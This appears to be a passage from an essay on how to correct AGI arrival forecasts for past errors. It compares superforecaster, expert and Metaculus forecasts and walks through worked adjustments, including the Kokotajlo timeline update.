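Superforecasters have already shortened their forecasts by more than the change recommended in the first example. The comparison is rough because LEAP's definition of AGI is probably harder to meet than the XPT's definition of "advanced AI", and LEAP's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Comparing probabilities instead of dates avoids the second problem. The superforecasters' latest answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, about double the chance they gave in 2022 for arrival by 2050.

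Experts' forecasts have barely changed. Their latest answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, compared with 45.5% among the XPT's experts. The two panels consist of different people answering different questions, so this doesn't prove that experts ignored four years of progress. It does mean that reweighting now has much less effect, since giving one group all the weight would change a pooled date by only a year or two.

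Metaculus users revised their forecasts the most, but not steadily. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in early 2025. The median moved to about 2033 by early 2026, then back to November 2030 later in the year, and was 15 April 2030 after mid-November. Comparing only the first and last medians would miss these changes. The range covering the middle half of the forecast also narrowed, from 11.5 years in early 2025 to 8.5 years in mid to late 2026.

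Forecasters can also overcorrect. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes how the predicted date for weakly general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed, and Metaculus users later moved the date to September 2027. One reason may be that the same system must be able to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which few companies have much reason to work on. Anyone who had shortened the January 2026 forecast further because AI tends to beat expectations would have made it worse.

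Individual forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasts, mostly from named researchers, for when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

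FutureSearch admits to having a sense of which way its next revision will go, and rightly treats that as a reason to revise now. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, but thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 40% and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 20%. The average of those future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 36% (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20), so the forecast should already be 36%. Similarly, someone who generally expects AI to keep beating forecasts should include that expectation in their current forecast.

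Some forecasters correct the faulty assumption instead of the final date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would value above its human software engineers. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four, and his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The second change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new rate.

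This approach is better than a general correction when a forecaster has an explicit model, because other people can check each change. It can still leave large errors. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, after METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic surprised them.

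Keeping a model's output separate from the final forecast makes it easier to avoid correcting for the same errors twice. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its models' results separately from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include adjustments for whatever the models leave out. A correction for past errors can reasonably be added to the model results, but the all-things-considered forecasts may already include one.

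The correction to a recent forecast should use only what has happened since it was made. The superforecasters' date of 2047, for example, is about 20 years from now. If the surprises since May amount to one independent case with a ratio of 0.6, the first method moves the date to about 2044, or to 2046 if the case is given half relevance.

The mathematics results were much more extreme, with a ratio of about 0.1 against LEAP's 2025 forecast. LEAP's experts gave answers of 10% by 2027 and 50% by about 2038, which fit a case spread of about 1.3. With that spread, this single ratio moves the AGI date from 2047 to 2042, or to 2044 at half relevance. A spread of 0.8 would move it to 2037, but would imply that the experts were more certain than their answers suggest. Even 2042 and 2044 are somewhat too early, because the panel had already seen part of the progress in mathematics when it gave its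 AGI dates in the spring.
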